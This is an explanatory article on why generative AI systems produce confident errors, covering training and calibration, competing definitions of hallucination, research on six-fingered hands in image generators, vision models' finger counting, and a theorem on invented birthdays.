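# Why AI systems make confident errors, from six-fingered hands to invented facts, and why user feedback does not easily correct them

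## How generative models are trained and what counts as a confident error

A generative model is a computer system that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images or other data resembling them. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, as do programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. Much of their output is right, but some of it is false or impossible and looks no different from the rest. A model may draw a hand with six fingers, or give an exact date of birth for a person whose birthday appeared nowhere in the examples. A confident error is an output like these, which is wrong but shows no sign of doubt.

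In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT's answer gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common of several meanings. Claude's answer named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for context.

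People often explain such errors by saying that AI systems predict outputs without modelling what the outputs describe. To judge that explanation, readers need to know what the systems predict and how training changes them.

### Predicting text

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the task with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The words "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. A language model, which is a generative model for text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. "Right" might get a high probability, "back" a lower one and "purple" almost zero. The program then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

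The probabilities come from training. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the process as guessing, checking and updating. Suppose a text begins "Mary had". Given only "Mary", the model produces probabilities for the next word. A mathematical procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, so that "had", the actual next word, becomes a little more probable. This process repeats for each following word, through billions of sentences.

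Nothing in this process writes down a fact about Mary. According to OpenAI, its models keep no copies of their training texts, and learning consists only of small changes to the weights. A model can still repeat a passage word for word, and the same page mentions removing duplicate content to reduce that risk. But the basic point is not in dispute. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of these systems, observes that nobody can point to the place in a language model where everything about a Mr Thompson is stored, or to a procedure for updating it. Answers about Mr Thompson draw on weights that also serve answers about other people and subjects, so changing one answer by training means changing numbers on which many other answers depend.

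### Removing noise from images

Many image generators instead use diffusion models, which learn to predict a clean picture from one spoiled with random noise, sometimes lightly and sometimes almost completely. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and has the model remove a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) compares this to ink spreading through water, run backwards. In systems that take written requests, the text guides each step.

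The finished image has a general likeness to the training pictures but is rarely a copy of one. The same article gives the example of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which could paint goldfish drinking Coca-Cola on a beach, although its training pictures almost certainly never showed the three together. *Generating radio continuum survey maps of arbitrary size with latent diffusion models* (2026), which applies the method to maps of the radio sky, describes the result as a novel image that resembles a sample from the training data.

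Instead of using diffusion, some systems cut images into tokens and predict the tokens in sequence, much as a language model predicts text (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). With either method, training measures how well the model's predictions match real pictures, and a hand counts only as part of a picture.

### Training after pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits a model to a huge body of data. After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Companies therefore train the model further, and all of this later training is called post-training. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

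Feedback training is the form of post-training in which human judgments set the target. In the usual version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give high scores to the sort of answer people chose. They then adjust the original model to score well. Some judges check facts and some do not, and the reward model learns only from their preferences, so a false answer that they liked counts as a good one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work that found reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

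Another kind of post-training does check correctness. On mathematics problems and other tasks with a verifiable result, developers can reward the model only when its final answer passes an automatic test. This training accounts for part of recent models' skill in mathematics. It is limited to questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots.

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* concedes that fine-tuning sometimes falls short of both what the company intended and what the user wanted.

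### Three senses of "confident"

Researchers use the word "confident" for at least three things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the main signals of confidence.

Confidence can refer to an answer's tone. An answer may state a date flatly, hedge, or give a figure such as "I am 80% sure". Tone is the only sign of confidence that a user normally sees.

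The model also assigns a probability to its words, which chatbots rarely display. This probability is a poor guide to truth on its own, because a true answer with twenty possible phrasings has its probability split among them. An answer the model gave a probability of 30% can read exactly like one it gave 99%.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration describes a large set of answers as a whole, so even a perfectly calibrated model may give no indication of which answers are wrong. This happens, for example, when a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time.

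Post-training can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six openly available models before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They grouped each model's answers into ten bands by the probability the model assigned them, then measured the average gap between that probability and the share of answers that were right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% while the gap grew from 0.057 to 0.109. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.42. The gap grew in all six models. The conversational format contributed a little to this effect, but most of it came from the training itself. The models also reported more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as the user's.

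These results concern multiple-choice questions, and the good calibration of pretrained models may not extend far beyond them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration gaps above 0.3 on mathematics problems for every base model tested. Training on checkable answers then made the overconfidence worse, so even a training stage that tests correctness does not guarantee good calibration. The confidence that models state in words can also fail to match their accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, the success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but the average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

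The leading commercial models are hard to compare on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

An error counts as confident here if its tone is confident, because tone is what can mislead a reader. The model may still have assigned the false answer a low probability. Images have no equivalent of the word "probably", and a sixth finger has the same skin and shading as the other five.

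### What "hallucination" means

Researchers call most of these errors hallucinations but have not agreed on what the word covers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a 2026 paper on how users perceive such errors, describes an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners that found the definition was shifting.

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term. In early work on sharpening low-resolution photographs, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, a model "hallucinated" when it added plausible detail to a blurred face, as its makers intended. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning later changed. Machine translation researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. In work on summaries, it came to mean any statement that the source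 document did not support, even a true one. As language models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world.

Definitions of hallucination can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries could call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions could call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every study state which reference it treats as true and what takes priority when sources disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference. They describe this as inaccurate "world modeling", but the test covers only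 claims a user can see, so one can apply it without knowing what happens inside the model.

Kalai and colleagues use a shorter definition, confident and plausible falsehoods, which comes close to "confident error" for text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower one. It studies "confabulations", claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate it. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. The paper excludes cases where a model repeats a popular misconception every time because its training data contained it, since those errors have a different cause. The two definitions would therefore give different error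 rates for the same set of answers.

Some researchers would drop the term "hallucination" altogether. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no external cause, but a language model perceives nothing. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) think a better term is "confabulation", which in psychiatry means filling a gap in memory with a plausible invention, without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines, though one could say the same of "confabulation".

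The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a different objection. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they point out that when Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. But a chatbot produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and no faculty for tracking the truth has broken down. They recommend the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

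### Two readings of the usual explanation

The essay also claims that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, and that there is little reason to think the outputs connect to any internal representation. The two claims are easy to confuse, and both can be mistaken for the idea that models predict without modelling, but they need separate evidence.

On the weak reading of the claim about training, training rewards output that resembles the data, without any check on whether it is true. NIST takes roughly this view when it calls confabulation a natural result of systems whose outputs approximate the statistics of their training data. The weak reading describes pretraining well. It fits feedback training less well, because some judges do check facts, and it is false of training on verifiable answers. It can therefore apply only to the stages and subjects where no such check exists,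 and it is unclear how many of the errors it explains.

According to the strong reading, the finished model has no representation of the thing it depicts, whether that is a hand, a chessboard or a person's life. Marcus comes nearest to defending this view, arguing that language models lack a world model, which Marcus defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. Marcus blames this lack for a newspaper's summer reading list that paired real authors with invented books, and for the five-legged puppy ChatGPT produced when asked to draw an upside-down dog. Marcus was writing in June 2025 about systems that have since been replaced, and allowed one possible exception, a model trained on the board game Othello. Because Marcus requires a stable and reliable representation, a model with a patchy representation of hands would fail Marcus's standard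 but still disprove the claim that it has none.

Neither reading implies the other. Training that rewards only resemblance might still produce a model that represents hands, if representing them makes the pictures easier to predict. And a model with an excellent representation of how birthdays work could still give the wrong date for a stranger. An invented birthday is therefore a good test of the weak reading but poor evidence about the strong one. Better evidence about the strong reading comes from models trained on taxi routes or planetary orbits, because researchers know the true map or law and can compare it with what the model has learned. The six-fingered hand seems at first to support both readings.

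## Hands with six fingers from image generators

Programs that turn written requests into pictures reached a wide public in 2022, and hands soon became their best-known fault. A portrait could have convincing skin, hair and light but show a hand with six fingers, or with two fingers melted into one. People came to treat a wrong number of fingers as the tell-tale sign of an AI picture. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of labelled defects in generated images, and hand errors are the most common label in all five, appearing on between 24% and 63% of the images. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge pictures from SDXL, an open generator released in 2023. The judges found an anatomical error in 97.5% of the pictures, but this figure includes faults anywhere on the body, and the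 requests were hard, with many gestures and hands touching things.

People proposed several explanations for the extra fingers. Hands have many joints and take many poses. In ordinary photographs they are small and often half hidden, and captions rarely mention fingers. Some people also argued that a program trained on flat pictures does not learn a hand's three-dimensional shape. *HandEval* (2025) still gives small size and complex structure as the reasons hands are difficult. If small, half-hidden hands were the main cause, a generator trained only on clear photographs of hands should draw them correctly.

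In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on 5,000 photographs from a public collection in which 190 people of various ages opened and closed their hands against a plain white background. The model still produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six, seven or eight. The extra fingers were as sharp as the rest, whereas a model that had simply learned badly might be expected to produce blurred hands.

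The error can therefore occur without poor photographs, though they may make it worse. The training set of 5,000 pictures was very small compared with those of commercial generators.

### Mode interpolation

Aithal and colleagues' explanation begins with the score, the quantity a diffusion model follows when it removes noise. For any noisy picture, the score gives the direction in which a small change would most increase the picture's probability, and how steep that increase is. In symbols, if p(x) is the probability density of the data at x, then

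score(x) = d/dx log p(x).

Real data often fall into clusters, or modes, with empty space between them. Mode interpolation is the production of samples in that empty space.

The simplest experiment in Aithal and colleagues' paper uses single numbers instead of pictures. The training data were 50,000 numbers from three equally common clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.05. A sample at 1.5 is therefore ten spreads from the nearest centres. In 100 million draws from the true distribution, fewer than one on average would fall more than six spreads from the nearest centre. Yet when the researchers generated 100 million numbers from the trained model, some fell in the gaps between the clusters.

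To see why, take a value of 1.49 near the end of denoising. Near a single cluster, the score equals the distance to the centre divided by the square of the spread. This gives −0.49/0.0025, or −196, which a faint pull from the cluster at 2 reduces to about −189. The minus sign means "move down, towards 1". At 1.51 the score is about +189, which means "move up, towards 2". The true score therefore changes from strongly negative to strongly positive within a fiftieth of a unit.

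Neural networks tend to learn gradual curves, so they fit a jump like this poorly. The researchers plotted the learned score beside the true one and found a gentler slope where the jump should have been, most clearly in the last twenty or so of the 1,000 steps. The push towards either cluster is weak in the middle of that slope. A value that arrives there late can run out of steps before it reaches a cluster, and the program outputs something like 1.5.

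A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers ran the same denoising process with the true score, which they could calculate because they had designed the data. No samples appeared in the gaps, so the fault lay in the learned approximation. Changes in the error's frequency also fit the explanation. More training data and more denoising steps both reduced it, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples in the widened gap. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the erroneous samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

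Averaging the pixels of two photographs of hands gives a double exposure, so it isn't obvious how a six-fingered hand could lie between them. In a second experiment, which addresses this problem, Aithal and colleagues trained a network on pictures with three columns, which could hold a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half and never more than once. About 5% of the generated pictures broke the rule, for example by showing two squares. The researchers then mapped the network's internal activations in two dimensions. Pictures with a square near the top formed one region and pictures with a square near the bottom formed another, while those with two squares lay in between. This suggests that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation of the picture. The evidence is weaker than in the number experiment, because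 maps of this kind can distort distances.

The same explanation suggests a way to detect faulty samples. At every step, a diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will be. This estimate settles for a normal sample, but it should keep changing for a sample stuck between clusters. The researchers measured how much the estimate varied over a range of steps and discarded the samples with the highest variance. On the numbers, this removed 95% of the impossible samples and kept 98% of the good ones. On the shapes, both figures were 95%.

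The filter worked less well on hands. On a manually labelled set of 88 generated hands with five fingers and 40 with a wrong number, it could remove 80% of the faulty images and keep 81% of the good ones. Faulty hands would then fall from 31% of the set to about 10%. The researchers treat this result as proof that mode interpolation occurs in real photographs. That seems too strong, because an unstable estimate could also accompany other kinds of failure. The decisive control is also missing, because nobody has a formula for the true distribution of hand photographs.

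### Pictures made from patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) starts from the puzzle that a network that learned the score of its training set perfectly could only reproduce that set. At each step, the score would pull the noisy picture towards every training picture, most strongly towards those it already resembled. As the picture moved closer to one of them, that pull would grow, until the process ended in an exact copy. Anything original in a diffusion model's output therefore comes from a failure to learn the score exactly.

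Their theory attributes this failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design that passes small filters across a picture. One is locality: the change to each pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it. The other is equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible score under these two restrictions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the formula is

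pull on a pixel = sum over all training patches of [weight × (patch's central pixel − current pixel)] ÷ noise variance.

A patch is a window-sized piece of any training picture, and its weight depends on how closely it matches the current window compared with all other patches. Each part of the new picture drifts towards the patch that fits it best. Distant parts can drift towards patches from different training pictures, which produces a patch mosaic.

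The smallest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. With three-by-three-pixel windows, the formula allows any picture in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the window around it, and the number of such pictures grows exponentially with picture size. Each small piece fits the training set, but the whole picture may resemble neither training picture.

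Kamb and Ganguli measured the windows in trained networks and found that they start large, when the picture is mostly noise, and shrink to less than about five pixels in the late stages. At that point, the pixels that may become a trouser leg get no information about how many legs the picture already has. Networks trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of tiny pictures of clothes, produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Given the same starting noise, the formula produced the same faults in the same pictures.

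The theory's main strength is that it successfully predicts individual pictures. The researchers measured the match with r², which is 1 when predicted and actual pixel values agree perfectly. They had to set only the window sizes from the trained networks. The table gives the median r² for two types of convolutional network.

| Training pictures | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
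| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The UNet figure for faces comes from a version of the theory without equivariance. The UNet had apparently learned where in the frame eyes and mouths belong. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95, for the best network on CIFAR10.

The fit is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. On 100 pictures from a CIFAR10 network with attention, the median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies its training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the network's output looked like the predicted mosaic, but with part of it formed into a coherent object. Attention seems to supply some of the overall organisation that local windows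 cannot.

### How the two explanations fit together

Both explanations start from an imperfectly learned score, but they differ on the cause. Mode interpolation requires only that the network learn a smooth curve where the true score jumps. It occurs even in data made of single numbers, which have no neighbouring pixels, so a narrow window cannot be the cause there. Kamb and Ganguli's formula involves no smoothing by a network, yet it still gives some trousers a third leg. Each mechanism can therefore produce impossible outputs without the other, though both could operate in the same generator. More data should reduce interpolation, while better connections between distant parts of a picture should reduce extra legs.

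A sixth finger comes from a model's imperfect fit to its training data, and the causes of that imperfection are particular to the network. A model that met its training goal perfectly on photographs of five-fingered hands would never draw one. The common explanation of such errors, that these systems only learn to resemble their data, is therefore incomplete. If it means that training contains no check on truth, it explains only why nothing stops a sixth finger from appearing. The stronger claim, that the model has no representation of what it depicts, holds in one narrow case. A network whose windows are five pixels wide cannot take account of the number of legs at that stage. This is a limit of the network's design, and attention at least partly removes it.

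Neither paper shows why a large commercial generator draws a particular bad hand. Aithal and colleagues call mode interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for extra fingers in large generators, and Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory only on small, simple pictures. Commercial generators learn from far bigger collections of pictures, follow written requests and generally use attention, and many work on a compressed version of the picture.

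### Measuring wrong finger counts

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the error occurs and tests whether the usual ways of improving a picture reduce it. The paper introduces three sets of training pictures with strict counting rules, together called CountHalluSet. In the first two sets, one of simple shapes and one of computer-rendered mugs, apples and clocks on a wooden table, each kind of object appears at most once in a picture. The third set has 5,050 photographs of real hands, all showing exactly five fingers. A generated picture that breaks its set's rule is a "counting hallucination".

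The researchers first used a classifier to set aside pictures of hands too malformed to count. A second program, trained on 2,000 generated hands with marked fingertips, counted the fingertips in the rest. When people checked 500 pictures, the classifier was more than 96% accurate and the counter more than 99%. The counter checks only the number of fingertips, so it passes a hand with five even if two are thumbs or all five are middle fingers.

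The researchers then varied the number of denoising steps. Most practical systems use a fast method with a few dozen steps, which follows a fixed path from the starting noise. The slower original method takes 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. The last column of the table shows wrong counts as a share of the hands clear enough to count.

| Method | Steps | Wrong finger count, % of all hands | Too malformed to count, % of all hands | Wrong count, % of countable hands |
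|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, first-order | 25 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 15.8 |
| Fast, first-order | 50 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 15.8 |
| Fast, first-order | 100 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 16.3 |
| Fast, second-order | 25 | 14.48 | 9.33 | 16.0 |
| Fast, second-order | 50 | 15.99 | 7.22 | 17.2 |
| Fast, second-order | 100 | 15.43 | 8.94 | 16.9 |
| Original | 1,000 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 11.0 |

Going from 25 to 100 steps reduced counting errors for shapes and rendered objects, but not for hands. Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps made wrong finger counts more common. With few steps, however, many hands were too mangled to count, and much of the increase came from extra steps turning some of these into clear hands with the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the first-order method's error rate barely changed. By either measure, the extra steps made the hands look better without correcting their fingers.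 The 1,000-step method did better, but it differs from the fast ones in more than the number of steps, so it is unclear which difference helped.

Standard quality scores also did not detect the problem. The most widely used, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Among the fast methods, the setting with the best FID, 23.42, had the highest rate of wrong finger counts. Mangled hands did raise the FID, with correlations above 0.88. A developer who chose settings by this score would therefore get fewer mangled hands but not fewer extra fingers.

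The error rates rose with the complexity of the subject. With the fast methods, they were roughly 2% to 4% for shapes, 8% to 10% for objects and 13% to 16% for hands. This gives some support to the old explanation that hands are complicated, although the three sets differ in other ways, including size. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large pretrained generator, and found the same trends as they changed its settings. For this model, they counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors, because they could not inspect its training data and real photographs often hide a finger.

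A model that generates a hand and its outline together had some success. At 50 steps with the second-order method, the rate of wrong finger counts fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, but the FID worsened from 23.42 to 32.07. The new model also had 50% more training than the old one, which may account for part of the gain. A similar adaptation of an older Stable Diffusion model reduced errors at 25 and 50 steps but increased them at 100.

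### Hands in 2026

Open generators have improved, but bad hands are still not rare on difficult requests. Li and colleagues' judges found errors in 45.2% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a generator released in 2024, compared with 97.5% of SDXL's pictures for the same 500 requests. The two models differ in scale and training method, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. Further training of FLUX.1-dev on human-checked images with plausible anatomy reduced its error rate only from 41.7% to 39.1%, as judged by an automatic system. Training on pairs of correct and deliberately damaged pictures was more effective, lowering the human-judged rate to 26.8%.

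The error rate depends heavily on the requests. For 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance and drama, the same automatic judge found errors in 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures, about half the model's rate on the harder set.

*When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people marked defects in 600 pictures from the commercial systems Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. The requests deliberately combined several people or objects with detailed positions and interactions. About half the pictures showed objects and scenes, and the rest showed people and hands. Most viewers saw no defect in 136 of the first group (roughly 45%), but in only 18 of the second (roughly 6%). A strange face or an artificial, computer-graphics look also counted as a defect, so the 6% is not a success rate for fingers. Imagen had the most defect-free pictures, nearly 70, yet viewers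 objected to the overall look of half its output. Midjourney's pictures looked more realistic but more often had faults in the details.

None of these figures measures how often a leading generator miscounts fingers on an ordinary request, but they do show that complicated scenes with people remained difficult in 2026. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) include a picture from ChatGPT Image 2, one of the newest systems they discuss, that is plausible as a whole but clearly wrong in several small areas. To build a test, they also searched about 13,000 pictures, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, for conspicuous faults. Besides wrong numbers of fingers or teeth, they list parts that merge or pass through each other, single parts that look warped or collapsed, impossible reflections and garbled writing. In many of these faults, as with the sixth finger, each small area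 is convincing but the whole is impossible.

Some tools repair a bad hand after the generator has finished. According to Li and colleagues, HumanRefiner redraws a figure using a corrected pose and then repaints damaged areas, while RealisHuman regenerates a malformed part and blends it into the original picture. *GenShield* (2026) combines repair with a written diagnosis. In one example, the diagnosis lists deformed thumbs and missing index fingers on both hands of a young man holding a book in a warehouse. These tools do not change the generator, so its next picture may have the same fault.

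Developers have also begun to include finger counts in their scoring rules. The rubric in *Mage-Flow* (2026), a paper on a new image generator, requires each visible hand to have exactly five distinct fingers. Training a generator against such a rule would add the missing check on fingers, but that check would be only as reliable as whatever counted them.

### Whether vision models can count fingers

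Vision-language models, which take a picture and answer questions about it, are the obvious candidates for that job. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 of them on 475 pictures with one conspicuous defect each and 356 real photographs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a defect in 99.4% of the faulty pictures, but also in about half of the real photographs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported none in the real photographs, but detected only 4.6% of the defects. The best compromise was the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which detected 83% of the defects and found no defect in 93% of the real photographs. Human raters scored nearly 100% on both sets of pictures.

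Gemini 3.1 Pro often got the details wrong even when it correctly reported a defect. It correctly answered all four questions about a faulty picture, including where the defect was and what was wrong, in only 53% of cases. A repair tool that relied on it would often repaint the wrong area.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, count the parts of things in pictures. It used 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and a copy in which an editing program had changed the number of some part, giving a rabbit four ears, for example. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5, the most accurate model on normal pictures at 96.9%, scored 47.5% on altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered picture,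 77% of their answers gave the usual number for that animal or object. Since a model can answer correctly about a normal picture from general knowledge, high scores on such pictures are weak evidence that it can count.

The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. If hands follow the same pattern, the models would overlook a missing finger more often than a sixth one, but the published averages cover all kinds of parts and give no separate figure for fingers.

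These tests mostly ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried. Warning the models that some pictures might be altered raised accuracy by a similar amount. But in an example from *CDH-Bench* (2026), a model reasoning about hands with unusual numbers of fingers went back and forth over which hand had six, and got the answer wrong.

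Machines can count fingers, as the fingertip counter with over 99% accuracy shows, but that program was trained on thousands of marked fingertips and only for that task. A general model has also learned that hands have five fingers, and this knowledge can override what is in the picture. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied this process in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that answered "five" when shown a six-fingered hand. They replaced parts of the network with approximations that are easier to interpret, then traced which internal features contributed to the answer. Features for "hand" were strongly active and activated those for "five", while features for "six" were no more active than those for unrelated numbers.

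The researchers also found features in the same model that can count things in a picture, but here the association between hands and five was stronger. So, contrary to the strong reading, this wrong answer did not come from a complete inability to represent number. The evidence comes from one small model that reads pictures rather than drawing them, and the tracing relied on human experts to label the features.

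## Birthdays that a language model makes up

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who works at OpenAI. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. False information in the training text is an unlikely cause here, because a model that had copied a wrong birthday from a web page would probably give the same date each time. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* in 2026.

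OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, draws an analogy with pet photographs. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to label new ones reliably. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program could learn the task, because a picture of a cat gives no clue to the cat's birthday, just as a stranger's name gives no clue to the stranger's.

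### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For birthdays, the valid texts are the true date for each person and "I don't know". The errors are the 364 other dates. The training text is a sample from a body of text that contains no errors.

They then imagine a test called "Is it valid?". Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Language models do not take this test during training, but their probabilities can be used to answer it. A text counts as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability of drawing any particular error at random.

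The main theorem connects mistakes on this test with mistakes in the model's own output:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model's probabilities label wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the source of the training data.

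Suppose a model's probabilities mislabel 10% of the test items and δ is 0.01. Each person has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The minimum error rate is then 2 × 0.1 − 0.0055 − 0.01, or about 0.18, which means at least 18% of the model's answers about birthdays must be false.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test. A false text that is labeled valid based on the model's probabilities appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high.

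The other kind of mistake is a true text labelled as an error. If such texts make up 16% of the source, they make up 8% of the test. About 16% of a well-calibrated model's output will then also be texts below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are only |V| true texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The bound is almost exact for a birthday that the training text never mentions. A model that must name a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so classifying dates by this threshold labels every one an error, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.73%.

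### Why calibration leads to errors

The theorem is useful only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Suppose that texts above the threshold make up 70% of the source but only 60% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by a suitable common factor, and lowering the rest to match, would make the real text more probable overall, which is what pretraining optimizes for. The researchers show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as that factor varies. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore have a δ near zero, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

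The theorem has to allow for models that make no errors. One such model answers every question with "I don't know". If 90% of the training answers give a date and 10% say "I don't know", this model abstains 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. It mislabels 45% of the test items. The theorem's floor is then 0.9 − 0.0055 − 0.9, which is below zero, so it excludes no error rate. A model that only recites true documents from its training set also makes no errors, and it is also miscalibrated because it never generates true statements it has not seen.

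A pretrained model can therefore avoid false birthdays only by failing at the task it was pretrained on. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve this, because a calibrated model would say "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the text, without learning which questions call for it.

There is only limited evidence that real pretrained models are calibrated in the way the theorem assumes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but they point out that the chart comes from a multiple-choice test. Their theory concerns the probabilities of whole facts in freely generated text, which are much harder to measure.

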